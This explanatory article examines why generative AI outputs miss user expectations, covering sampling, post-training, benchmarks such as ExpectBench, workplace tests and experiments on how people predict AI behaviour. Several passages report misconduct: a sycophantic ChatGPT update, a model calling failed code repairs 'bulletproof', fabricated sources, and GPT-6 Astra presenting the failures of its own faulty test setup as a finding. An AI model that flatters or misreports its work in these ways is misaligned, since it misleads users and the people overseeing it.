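# Why user expectations of generative AI outputs diverge from what the systems produce

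## What is an expectation, and how does a generative system produce an output?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, computer code and other material in response to a request, or prompt. The best-known text systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which are neural networks that have learned statistical patterns from enormous collections of writing. Users often get something other than what they had in mind. Sometimes the output contains a mistake. It can also be accurate and fluent but wrong for the purpose because it is too long, in the wrong tone, over-cautious, or much the same as what everyone else gets.

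Older software seldom causes this mismatch between expectation and output. A calculator has a fixed set of functions and gives the same result for the same input. A language model accepts requests for almost anything, at any level of detail, and its outputs are probabilistic. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, argue that this combination creates a new difficulty, because users must work out what the system can do, how to instruct it and what sort of output to look for before they type. They call the gap between a user's initial intention and a prompt that would achieve it the "gulf of envisioning". The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still counts this gulf among the core problems of design.

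### Three senses of "expectation"

The word "expect" covers at least three things: a prediction of what the system will return, a wish for a particular output, and a norm, which is what the user thinks the system ought to return.

People switch between these senses in ordinary speech, and a question that uses "expect" without specifying the sense can be impossible to answer. Rao and Pfeffer (2020), in *Types of Privacy Expectations*, recall asking an interviewee whether they expected a website to seek consent before sharing their data. The interviewee could not tell whether the question was about what the website should do or what it actually does.

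Researchers who study customers encountered the same ambiguity much earlier. Rao and Pfeffer build on a scheme by Miller, one of these researchers, who separated what a product's performance can be, what it will be, what it should be and what it must at least be. The last is the least a customer would tolerate, and it serves as the lower limit of a norm. Meirovich and Little, in *The Delineation and Interactions of Normative and Predictive Expectations in Customer Satisfaction*, use two imaginary customers waiting for a delivery to show why the distinction matters. One predicts a wait of two days but is unwilling to wait more than one, while the other predicts five days and would accept six. The first customer predicts faster service than the second, yet is the one who would say their expectations are low.

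Predictions and norms also change in different ways. According to Meirovich and Little, predictions rise or fall with each encounter. Norms come from the wider culture, hardly change after a single encounter, and tend to rise as technology improves. Someone who has received three dull outputs will predict a fourth, but will not start to think that dull outputs are good enough. Wishes can also differ from predictions. *Patient expectations for management of chronic non‐cancer pain*, a review of medical research, gives the example of a patient who wants a cure but expects only a minor reduction in pain.

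AI research also uses "expectation" in several senses. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, use it to mean what users hope to obtain, which their first message rarely spells out. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, study predictions by asking people to guess which choices an AI system will make. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) turns the prediction into a norm, holding that an assistant ought to act in line with its user's expectations, which means avoiding surprises as well as following instructions. A finding about one sense does not carry over to the others, since a system could be perfectly predictable and still be useless.

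### One toast, several verdicts

Suppose a woman asks a generative system to write a short toast for her sister's wedding. From past use, she predicts that the toast will be warm and a little generic. She wants it to last ninety seconds and make the room laugh. She also believes, without having thought about it much, that the system should not make up facts about her family.

If the system returns a pleasant paragraph about love, laughter and life's journey, her prediction was right and the output breaks none of her norms, but she cannot use it. If it returns a very funny but invented story about the day the two sisters sank a rowing boat, the output surprises her, comes close to her wish and violates her norm. In either case, the question of whether the toast "met her expectations" has no single answer.

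In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith separate a person's immediate desires from their final goals and from background desiderata, which are standards a response should meet even though the person might never think to mention them. For the toast, the immediate desire is a text of the right length. The final goal is for the sister to feel loved and the guests to enjoy themselves. The background desiderata might include that the toast be easy for an unpractised speaker to read aloud and that it not mention the bride's first husband.

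Almost none of this is in her eight words. Subramonyam and colleagues also use a toast as an example. Their short version is only a request for a toast for Taylor. Their fuller version adds that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring, and that the speech should be heartwarming, last about five minutes, and include some humour and good wishes for the golf course.

### From the prompt to the output

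In most products, the model receives a system prompt before the woman's sentence. This is a set of instructions from the developer, or from a business that has built its own service on the model, and the user usually cannot see it. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps put one at the start of every conversation to supply current information and encourage certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic's updates to this prompt do not apply to the interface through which programmers reach the model directly, so the model can receive the same request with different instructions depending on how the user reaches it. The product may also add notes from earlier chats or the user's standing preferences.

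A system prompt is separate from the model, and a developer can change it much faster than the model itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that had made ChatGPT too eager to please. The company edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the damage. Restoring the previous model took about another 24 hours.

The model then processes all this text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If "Good" has a probability of 0.3 as the first word of the toast, and "evening" has a probability of 0.6 after "Good", then the toast will open with "Good evening" 18 times in 100 on average, because 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Continuing the multiplication through the last token gives the probability of one complete toast. The probabilities of all possible responses to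 this prompt make up the output distribution.

The woman sees only one sample from that distribution, which the system draws token by token, usually with some randomness. The same prompt can therefore produce a sentimental toast on Monday and a funny one on Tuesday, even though the model hasn't changed. For the same reason, a single poor toast is weak evidence about the system. She may have had an unlucky draw, or she may have received what the model nearly always produces, and she can only find out by asking again.

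Other software may check the response before it reaches her. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points out that people interact with a system that includes monitoring and policy enforcement as well as the model. This software can withhold a response the model has already written. A wedding toast will seldom trigger it, but a joke about drugs at the hen party might.

### Base model and post-training

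The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pre-training, the network processes a huge quantity of text and adjusts its internal settings to better predict each next token. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given only the woman's request, a base model might continue with a second request, or with the worries of a forum user who has left the speech to the last minute, since both are plausible continuations.

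According to Anthropic, formatting the text as a dialogue is enough to turn a base model into a rudimentary assistant. The request fills the user's turn, and the model completes the turn of a character called the Assistant. Base models for images similarly learn to produce pictures like those in their training data. Many of them start each picture from random noise, which introduces chance into the output.

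Post-training turns the base model into the assistant that people use. OpenAI first fine-tunes the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt and the developer's reward signals give each one a score, called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers often derive the reward from people's choices between pairs of responses.

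There is some debate about what this second stage does inside the network. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them. Post-training uses the same calculations whether or not this is right.

### The reweighting formula

In its idealised form, reinforcement learning changes the output distribution by a simple rule. It multiplies each response's base probability by e (about 2.718) raised to the power β times the response's reward. Then it rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

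trained probability = base probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ (sum of the same product over all responses)

β is the optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training moves the model toward high-reward responses. Suppose the base model can produce only two toasts, a sentimental one with probability 0.8 and a funny one with probability 0.2. The sentimental toast has a reward of 0, the funny toast has a reward of 1, and β is 1.

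| Response | Base probability | Reward | e^(β × reward) | Product | Trained probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentimental toast | 0.8 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Funny toast | 0.2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

The products add up to 1.34, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The funny toast's share has doubled, but the woman will still get the sentimental one more often than not. The funny toast's share would be 0.65 at β = 2 and 0.97 at β = 5. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes the two extremes. At β = 0, the base model is unchanged. As β grows without limit, only the highest-reward responses that the base model could already produce remain.

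The rule comes from a compromise between raising the reward and staying close to the base model. Reward is an imperfect measure of what people value, and a model trained only to maximise it can drift into odd or degenerate text. Many training methods therefore include a penalty for moving away from the base model, as *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, gives the formula as the exact solution to one version of this problem, which is to maximise the average reward minus 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the base model, and is zero when the two are identical. It is the average, over the trained model's responses, of the logarithm of each response's trained probability divided by its base probability.

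In the toast example, with β at 1, a model that always returned the funny toast would receive a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1.61 (the logarithm of 1 ÷ 0.2), for a net score of −0.61. The unchanged base model scores 0.20. The best compromise is the 60/40 mixture, which receives a reward of 0.40 and a penalty of 0.11, for a net score of about 0.30.

Dividing one response's trained probability by another's cancels the rescaling and leaves the ratio of their base probabilities times e^(β × the difference in their rewards). So if two toasts have the same reward, training doesn't change their ratio, however high β is. A stock toast that was nine times as likely as a fresh one remains nine times as likely. A toast with zero probability under the base model can never appear.

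Real training only approximates this reweighting, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls an idealised form of the reinforcement learning that developers use. An actual run adjusts the network in many small steps and may stop well short of the solution. In a procedure like OpenAI's, it also starts from a model that has already been fine-tuned on examples, so the "base" probabilities in the formula are strictly those of the fine-tuned model.

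### Where a mismatch can enter

If the woman dislikes her toast, the cause may lie at any of six points, and she cannot tell which from the toast alone.

- She may have predicted badly, for instance by assuming that a system this fluent would write what a close friend would write.
- Her prompt leaves out the length, the humour and the first husband, so that many incompatible toasts would all satisfy its words.
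- The distribution that the model learned may favour stock phrases because so many of the wedding speeches in its training text contain them.
- The feedback in post-training may have rewarded a style that people pick in a quick comparison and would be embarrassed to read aloud.
- The developer pools the choices of many users to train one model, so a taste that most of them share can crowd out hers.
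- The developer's rules, some of them defaults that she could override and some of them fixed limits, may keep out the joke she was hoping for.

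## How often do outputs miss what users wanted?

There is no good general figure. To get one, researchers would need a random sample of conversations and a way to know what each user wanted, which people rarely write down. They have instead used indirect evidence, such as the corrections people type after a disappointing response, diaries of frustrating exchanges, and work samples graded by an employer.

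The largest attempt to measure this is ExpectBench, a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) that Li and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It measures what users wanted, inferred from what they typed next.

### Reading wishes from follow-up messages

ExpectBench draws on 4.8 million interactions from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. A user who replies "Can you tone it down a bit?" reveals something about what they wanted from the previous response. Li and colleagues kept conversations of 3 to 15 turns and left out coding and mathematics, where a response is usually either right or wrong. They also dropped very short and very long first messages, and required the response the user corrected to be at least 450 tokens long.

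A language model then read the follow-up messages and listed the expectations in them. It was instructed to skip new requests and not to guess at wishes the user had never expressed. After a manual check, the benchmark held 12,000 conversations in nine languages, half for training and half for testing. They contain 34,876 expectations, an average of 2.91 per conversation. The users' first messages average 366 tokens, far longer than the eight-word request for a wedding toast.

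In one conversation, a user pasted a résumé and an advertisement for a teaching job and asked for a cover letter. Over seven follow-ups, the user asked for three paragraphs, a less grandiose tone, more fun, then less excitement, a witty joke, and a mention of having just returned to America from China. The language model condensed all this into five expectations, including a personable tone with subtle humour.

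The user probably didn't have all of these wishes "in mind from the beginning", although Li and colleagues treat them that way. This user asked for more fun, got it, and then found the result too excited. People often discover what they want by reacting to a draft, so the first draft can't meet all of their wishes.

### What the scores measure

Each model in the test receives only the first message and writes a response. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then scores that response against each expectation:

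| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | The response explicitly fulfils every element of the expectation |
| 4 | Every element is present, with minor weaknesses |
| 3 | Some elements are present and at least one key element is missing |
| 2 | The response touches on related ideas but misses the core requirement |
| 1 | The response does not address the expectation |

The judge is instructed to be strict and to give no credit for vague or loosely related content. Li and colleagues average the scores within each conversation and then across conversations.

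GPT-4o had the highest average score, 2.72, and the other five models scored between 2.00 and 2.69. Because the scale starts at 1, a score of 2.72 is about 43% of the way from the worst possible result to the best. Scores varied widely between conversations, so the average combines some users who were served well with many who were served poorly.

A response can score low without containing an obvious mistake. One user asked for descriptions of six countries for a medieval fantasy game, with a list of points to cover for each, such as religion, economy and ruler. GPT-4o covered those points competently. But the user's follow-ups showed that they also wanted to know which countries bordered each other and which real civilisations could serve as inspiration, and the response included neither.

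Li and colleagues sorted the expectations into ten groups with GPT-4o's help. All six models did comparatively well on coherence and consistency (how a response is organised and presented). They did worst on versatility (offering several ways to solve a problem), compliance (being accurate and following the user's specific instructions) and practicality (giving realistic, usable detail). Practicality and compliance were also among the most common expectations.

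The differences between groups are modest. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, averaged 2.47 on coherence and 1.95 on versatility, so even its best group scored well below "partially satisfied". The groups also overlap. For example, a request to extend a discussion of cyberbullying to 800 words counts as coherence but could as easily count as compliance. The set-up also capped responses at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, which is fewer than the 800 requested.

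### Why 2.72 is not a failure rate

ExpectBench includes only conversations in which the user came back to correct or add something, so it excludes, for example, someone who received a usable cover letter and closed the window.

The benchmark also selects for failures within each conversation. Li and colleagues describe the expectations as things the user required but did not get from the initial response. The original cover letter therefore earns no credit for being in the right language, addressing the right school or reporting the résumé accurately. Because the benchmark in effect tests only what ChatGPT had already got wrong, a low score is compatible with most users being content most of the time.

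The filters removed conversations for their length, language and subject, whether or not the user was happy, so it would be just as wrong to conclude that only 0.25% of conversations (12,000 of 4.8 million) go badly.

As a judge, GPT-4o ordered the responses much as people did, but often gave a neighbouring score. Li and colleagues compared its scores with those of four people on 283 of the expectations. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.963 with the people's combined scores. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.626.

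GPT-4o also graded its own outputs. A slight bias in its own favour could account for its lead of 0.03 over the next model, so its first place is uncertain. But such a bias would raise its score, so it cannot explain its low score of 2.72.

The models' age and size are a bigger problem for judging current systems. Five of the six have 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which was small even when Li and colleagues tested them. The leading systems of late 2026 are far more capable than any of the six. They may still miss unstated wishes, but we can't tell from these scores how often.

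### Could the model have known?

Li and colleagues also tested whether models could anticipate users' expectations. They gave each model only the first message and asked it to list what the user would care about, allowing 3, 5, 8 or 10 predictions. They measured coverage, the share of the user's actual expectations that at least one prediction matched in meaning. If a user had three expectations and the model's ten predictions matched one of them, coverage for that conversation would be 33%.

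The best model reached only about 40%, even though it could make ten predictions and users had revealed fewer than three expectations on average. The models predicted wishes about organisation and presentation better than those about practical detail or compliance, matching the pattern in the satisfaction scores. Li and colleagues conclude from this that the mismatch comes mainly from models failing to infer what users value, and less from weak writing.

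The same pattern would appear if the first messages did not contain the information. Some of Li and colleagues' example expectations look nearly impossible to guess, such as a small butterfly on a girl's hand or a schedule change in January. A thoughtful reader could guess others. A job applicant will probably want the letter to cite concrete experience from the résumé, and a game designer may well want to know which countries share a border. The 40% figure combines both kinds, and a human editor working from the same messages would also miss much of what users wanted. Experiments that delete known requirements from a prompt can separate the two more cleanly, because the researcher knows what is missing.

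The scoring also makes no allowance for asking the user a question instead of guessing. A response that only asked how formal the letter should be would presumably score 1 on most expectations, even if the user would have welcomed the question.

### LENS, a partial remedy

Li and colleagues propose LENS, a method that gives a model a hint about what the user likely expects. A second language model, the "observer", reads the user's message and turns it into a numerical representation. A small network, the "projector", then converts that representation into a form the main model can process alongside the message.

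Training adjusts only the projector. The main model receives a message from the training set along with the projector's signal, and has to output the expectations that the user later revealed. Each adjustment makes the model more likely to output those expectations. After training, the main model receives a new message and the projector's signal for it, and writes an ordinary response.

Li and colleagues compared LENS with two kinds of fine-tuning, which change the main model. One trained the model on the lists of expectations, and the other trained it on responses that GPT-4o had written to satisfy those expectations.

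| Model | Unmodified | Fine-tuned on expectations | Fine-tuned on responses | LENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.17 | 2.21 | 2.33 | 2.37 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.39 | 2.39 | 2.44 | 2.50 |

LENS improved scores for both models and in all ten groups of expectations, so the benefit looks consistent, but it is small. Llama gained 0.20, about 7% of the gap between its original score and a perfect 5, and Mistral gained 0.11, about 4% of its gap. Llama improved most on consistency, by 0.38, and least on versatility, by 0.12, even though versatility was its weakest area originally.

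The gains may be small because much of the missing information was never in the message. The projector's signal comes from the user's first message, so it can indicate what people who write such messages tend to want, but not that this particular applicant would like a joke.

### Users who give up, and users with nothing to report

A method that relies on corrections also misses dissatisfied users who don't make any. Diaries can capture some of them. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 researchers from engineering, the social sciences and the humanities to record misaligned exchanges with the language models they used as research assistants. Participants received the diary form two weeks before a workshop. For each incident, they noted what they had been trying to do, how the output differed from what they expected, how they responded and how it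 ended.

The definition of misalignment was deliberately broad. It covered any moment when the response "didn't quite fit the situation", including when it did not match what felt right or seemed important. The diaries therefore mix all three senses of expectation, and the entries show how differently they can fail:

- One participant found that the model had invented something that was not part of the theory under discussion, though it fitted the evidence. Others met non-existent authors and fabricated links.
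- A participant who asked broadly for publications on movements against slavery received mostly American material.
- ChatGPT described its repairs to a participant's code as "bulletproof", and they did not work.
- Another participant spent longer prompting for a drawing than it would have taken to draw it.

Invented sources violate a norm that nearly every researcher holds. The American material is a milder case because it matched the wording of the request but not the breadth the participant had in mind. The failed repairs contradicted a prediction that the model's output had encouraged.

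Most of those who tried to fix the problem rewrote their instructions or added examples. One started a new session so that earlier prompts would not affect the output, and another added "a bit of angry wording". Some were reluctant to do any of this, including one participant who knew no prompting tricks and "wasn't really interested to learn" them. In the workshops, several groups described discarding the output or not using the model at all as a legitimate response to misalignment. In a chat log, someone who abandons the output looks the same as someone who got what they needed, because both conversations stop. ExpectBench therefore leaves out some failures as well as the successes, and its data cannot show which omission is larger.

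A few diarists reported no misalignment. They said they had received nuanced information or correct sources, and credited the effort they had put into their initial prompts. This is suggestive because the form had asked them to look for problems, but it is weak evidence that careful prompting was the cause, since these participants may also have had easier tasks or more experience. Arzberger and colleagues recruited the 12 participants through their own academic networks, so the study is more useful for identifying kinds of mismatch than for estimating how often they occur.

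### Mismatches that a user may not notice

A user can see immediately that a generated face looks wrong, but a jobseeker who receives a plausible list of careers can't easily tell that it reflects a stereotype about women. The jobseeker therefore doesn't know there is a problem to correct or record in a diary.

Motnikar, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations*, looked for problems of this kind in the logs of a career-advice chatbot. A major European public employment service had launched it in early 2024, combining ChatGPT with databases of jobs and training courses. Users soon complained publicly of false information and biased responses. Motnikar and colleagues say the chatbot technically avoided discrimination by suggesting a variety of careers, but its recommendations still subtly reinforced gender stereotypes.

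The logs for February and March 2024 contained 16,908 sessions. The researchers screened 1,863 of the most relevant conversations and closely analysed 187 that were ethically sensitive, which included 593 chatbot outputs. For each problem, they recorded the value at stake, how the output undermined it and the harm to the user. For instance, an incorrect statement about a training course would count as a failure of truthfulness that leaves the user misinformed. They identified nine core values and 32 types of misalignment.

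The researchers applied these norms themselves, so they could notice harms that users had overlooked, but users might not have minded some of the outputs they flagged. The researchers divided the conversations among themselves and discussed their judgements, but they rejected statistical measures of agreement as too crude for questions of value. Readers therefore cannot tell how often a second team would have flagged the same outputs.

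These numbers do not give a failure rate either. The researchers chose the 187 conversations, 1.1% of all sessions, because they were ethically sensitive, and the 593 outputs are everything the chatbot wrote in them, good and bad. A dull or badly organised answer about an apprenticeship, of the kind common in ExpectBench, would not have qualified unless it touched on one of the nine values.

### Work that an employer would accept

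The most recent evidence concerns much stronger models and much longer tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has been testing whether models can do its staff's jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November 2026, none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

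This test also measures a norm, but one the employer had set as a condition of acceptable work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round, held in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. Each had one attempt per task, with no human help.

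*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores each model by the share of Epoch's requirements that its work met. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. The top models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

Hong and colleagues note that a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it, so a score of 65% does not mean that Epoch could use 65% of the work. Someone still has to find and repair each fault. How much that matters depends on the user. The woman with the wedding toast can cross out a bad line in seconds, while a fault in an experiment may take a specialist hours to find.

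One of the October faults was of that second kind. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A gap in the prompt doesn't explain this, because any competent researcher would want to know that the test setup was faulty. In a design task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where a human designer made a clean and simple one. Fable had many examples of Epoch's house style, but the requirement was present only as a pattern in those examples.

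The leading models did better on well-defined tasks, such as most coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. Models with downloadable weights had trouble even with the well-defined tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart.

Epoch's results come from one organisation with exacting standards, and with only one attempt per task, they depend a good deal on chance. The choice of tasks also lowers the average. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

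## How do people predict what a system will do, and why are they wrong?

ExpectBench and Epoch's work samples compare outputs with what somebody wanted. People can also be wrong about what a system will do. For example, someone may let an AI system make a decision because they assume it will choose as they would, and that assumption can be wrong even when the system works as its developer intended.

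Users have little evidence for predicting what a system will do. They can't see the model's probabilities, and they have usually watched it handle only a few kinds of request. They know much more about how people behave, and several experiments suggest that they use this knowledge to predict what an AI will do. He and colleagues distinguish two forms of projection. In anthropomorphic projection, a person expects the AI to choose as people in general would, and in self-projection, as they personally would.

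### Guessing an AI's choices

In January 2025, He and colleagues recruited 300 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. The participants first made nine choices that affected their own pay, in tokens worth a tenth of a cent. For example, they decided how much to bet on a gamble, how much to give to a stranger, and how many extra tokens would persuade them to wait another month for payment. They also played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

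The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot had chosen in the same problems on behalf of a human user. They saw its instructions, which described a decision-making agent working for a busy user, and learned that it had answered each problem thousands of times. Each prediction within 10% of the chatbot's average choice earned 100 tokens. The participants did not know that the chatbot was GPT-4o.

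None of the nine problems has an answer that is right for everyone. For example, how much to give a stranger depends on how generous a person is, so assuming that a capable AI will get it right doesn't help people predict its answer.

| Problem | Participants' average choice | Their average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of getting back three times the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
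| Tokens given away out of 100, when the recipient gets double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Rate of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

Participants expected GPT-4o to behave much like themselves. It gave away far more than they predicted but cooperated far less, so they were not simply too optimistic or too pessimistic about its character. In the problem with the doubled gift, the human and AI averages were 35.1 tokens apart, and the average prediction was only 3.7 tokens from the human average, about 10% of the way to the AI average. Across the nine problems, this figure ranged from 8% to 20%.

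To measure self-projection, He and colleagues compared participants with one another. Everyone was guessing the same number, so well-informed participants would make the same prediction however generous they were themselves. But for each extra token that participants gave away in the doubled-gift problem, their prediction for the AI rose by about half a token. The increase was between 0.35 and 0.49 in eight of the nine problems. In the prisoner's dilemma it was 0.15, meaning that people who cooperated predicted a cooperation rate 15 percentage points higher than people who did not.

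To check whether participants were simply repeating their own answers from memory, He and colleagues included one problem, about sharing 200 tokens, that appeared only in the prediction stage. Participants' choices in the other sharing problems explained 10% to 18% of the variation in predictions for this problem, while their choices in the gambling problems explained less than 4%. This suggests that people projected a trait, such as generosity, and not just a number they had recently typed.

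Some self-projection is defensible, because a person who knows only that the AI learned from human writing has reason to treat their own taste as one clue to its behaviour. People also project onto each other. In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted the choices of other people instead of an AI. Participants' own choices influenced their predictions about as strongly as before, with projection onto the AI averaging 0.87 times the strength of projection onto people across the nine problems.

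The average predictions, however, were much more accurate about other people than about the AI. In the doubled-gift problem, the new participants gave away 21 tokens on average and predicted that others would give 25. A group can fairly safely predict human behaviour from its members' own choices, because generous and stingy guessers balance out near the human average, but that average is a poor prediction for an AI that chooses differently.

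### Experience, and the choice of model

When He and colleagues compared people who used generative AI at least two days a week with everyone else, and paying subscribers with non-subscribers, neither the regular users nor the subscribers projected significantly less or predicted GPT-4o's choices more accurately. For the regular users, the data are compatible with a reduction in self-projection of up to 0.16, from a typical level of about 0.4, so experience might help a little but is unlikely to remove the bias.

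Two days a week is a low threshold, though, and ordinary use rarely tests this kind of prediction. Someone who uses a chatbot to polish emails doesn't find out how it would divide 100 tokens with a stranger. So the null result doesn't show whether people would learn from direct feedback on their predictions.

The anthropomorphic gap also depends on the model. He and colleagues gave the same problems to three other models. In the first gamble, GPT-4o bet 12 tokens on average, its smaller version GPT-4o-mini bet 21, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash bet 32 and Gemini 1.5 Pro bet all 100, so no single prediction about "an AI chatbot" could have been right for all four. In 5 of the 27 comparisons with the other models, the average prediction was closer to the AI's choice than to the human average, and all five involved the two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o also had to answer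 without writing out any reasoning, and a model that reasons first might choose differently.

### What a wrong prediction costs

He and colleagues use a simple model to work out when these mistakes do harm. Each person has a type, θ, which measures how far their taste differs from the average person's. The AI treats everyone alike. It makes the choice that would suit the average person, plus some bias, b. The user expects something else:

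predicted AI choice = average person's best choice + ρ × θ + r × b

Here ρ is the share of their own taste that users attribute to the AI, and r is the fraction of its bias that they notice. Someone with accurate beliefs would have ρ = 0 and r = 1. In the experiment, ρ was typically about 0.4 and r was between 0.08 and 0.20.

Suppose a charity asks a woman for a donation. The right amount depends on how effective the charity is, which she doesn't know. She can give her usual amount, spend time researching the charity and give exactly the right amount, or let an AI decide, which is free and takes no time. Her loss is the squared difference between what she gives and the ideal amount for her. Charities vary enough that giving her usual amount produces an average loss of 1 (the variance of the decision problem).

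Now suppose that the AI is unbiased and judges every charity perfectly for the average donor. The woman is more generous than average, with θ = 1.2, and her ρ is 0.5. She expects the AI to adjust halfway toward her taste and miss her ideal donation by 0.6, for a loss of 0.6² = 0.36. In fact it does not adjust at all, so it misses by 1.2, for a loss of 1.2² = 1.44.

She will therefore delegate whenever the research would cost her more than 0.36. Each time, she loses 1.44. Without the AI, she could have given her usual amount and lost only 1, so she is worse off with it even though it is free and unbiased.

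More unusual people can be safer. The next table compares three donors who are too busy to do any research, all with ρ = 0.5.

| θ | Loss expected from delegating | True loss from delegating | Loss from giving the usual amount | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 1 | Delegates, correctly |
| 1.2 | 0.36 | 1.44 | 1 | Delegates, wrongly |
| 2.5 | 1.56 | 6.25 | 1 | Gives the usual amount, correctly |

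The donor with θ = 2.5 also underestimates the mismatch, but it is so large that she still refuses to delegate. The switch from delegating to refusing happens at θ = 2. A busy donor just below that point delegates and loses almost 4, while one just above it keeps to her usual amount and loses 1.

A similar calculation shows how a better aligned AI can leave a user worse off. Suppose a busy donor with average taste (θ = 0) notices only half of the AI's bias (r = 0.5). If the AI always gives 2.2 too much, she expects it to be off by 1.1, for a loss of 1.21. Giving her usual amount has a loss of only 1, so she does that instead. The developer then reduces the bias to 1.8. She now expects a loss of 0.81 and delegates, but her true loss is 1.8² = 3.24. The AI has improved for every charity, yet her loss has more than tripled because she began delegating before the bias fell below 1, the point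 at which delegating becomes the better choice for her.

This dangerous range widens as a user notices less of the bias. When r is 0.15, near the middle of the measured values, the donor would accept an AI with a bias of up to 6.7.

The model covers a single decision without feedback, whereas a real donor might look at her bank statement and stop delegating. Participants in He and colleagues' study also only made predictions and never had to act on them. In the experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants did have to act, by choosing between an AI agent that relied on their stated preferences and one that relied on choices they had made. Most chose sensibly given their beliefs, with 82% picking an agent that they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong.

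### From one success to the next task

Many tasks have a right answer, and for these, users have to predict competence instead of taste. They can't test a general-purpose system on everything, so they see it do a few things and guess how well it will do others. This works well enough with people, since someone who can solve a hard equation can almost certainly add up a bill.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, describe the reasoning behind people's predictions as an "ability model". In this model, people assume that each person has a single level of ability in a subject and that tasks run from easy to hard in the same order for everyone. They therefore treat failure on an easy task as strong evidence of low ability and success on a hard one as strong evidence of high ability. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people go wrong when they apply the human order of difficulty to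 an AI.

One study compared ChatGPT's performance on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test with people's predictions of it. In August 2023, ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average adult. It did about as well on problems that most people failed as on problems that almost everyone solved. The 911 participants who predicted its performance expected it to do clearly worse on the problems that more people failed. For every additional 10% of people who got a problem wrong, they lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chance of success by about 3 percentage points. Another 222 participants, who predicted the performance of a randomly chosen person, lowered their estimate by 6.5 points. People evidently allowed for some difference between humans and AI, but not enough.

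Participants also lowered their expectations of ChatGPT more when it failed a problem that people find easy, and raised them more when it solved one that people find hard. Neither reaction made sense, because how hard a problem is for people was almost unrelated to whether ChatGPT solved it.

Dreyfuss and Raux ran a second experiment to see whether feedback would correct the error. People solved 78% of the easy mathematics problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best strategy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. With equal numbers of each, that strategy would solve 72% overall. Participants made 60 choices and saw the result of each before settling on a final strategy.

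In an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 34% of participants ended up giving every problem to an AI that had a name, a typewriter effect and a human-like description, even though they had watched it do worse than people on the easy problems. Only 15% did so when the AI was presented as a neutral "black box", and the share who found the best strategy rose from 55% to 73%. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of that improvement is uncertain.

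The same reasoning can make people trust a system too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed current and expecting parents mistakes made by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice and is usually accurate. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is as useless as one about baby food, but a person might plausibly misunderstand the question and give the first answer. Parents who saw the less human-like mistakes lost considerably more trust in Dewey. Afterwards, 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of parents who saw the more human-like mistakes.

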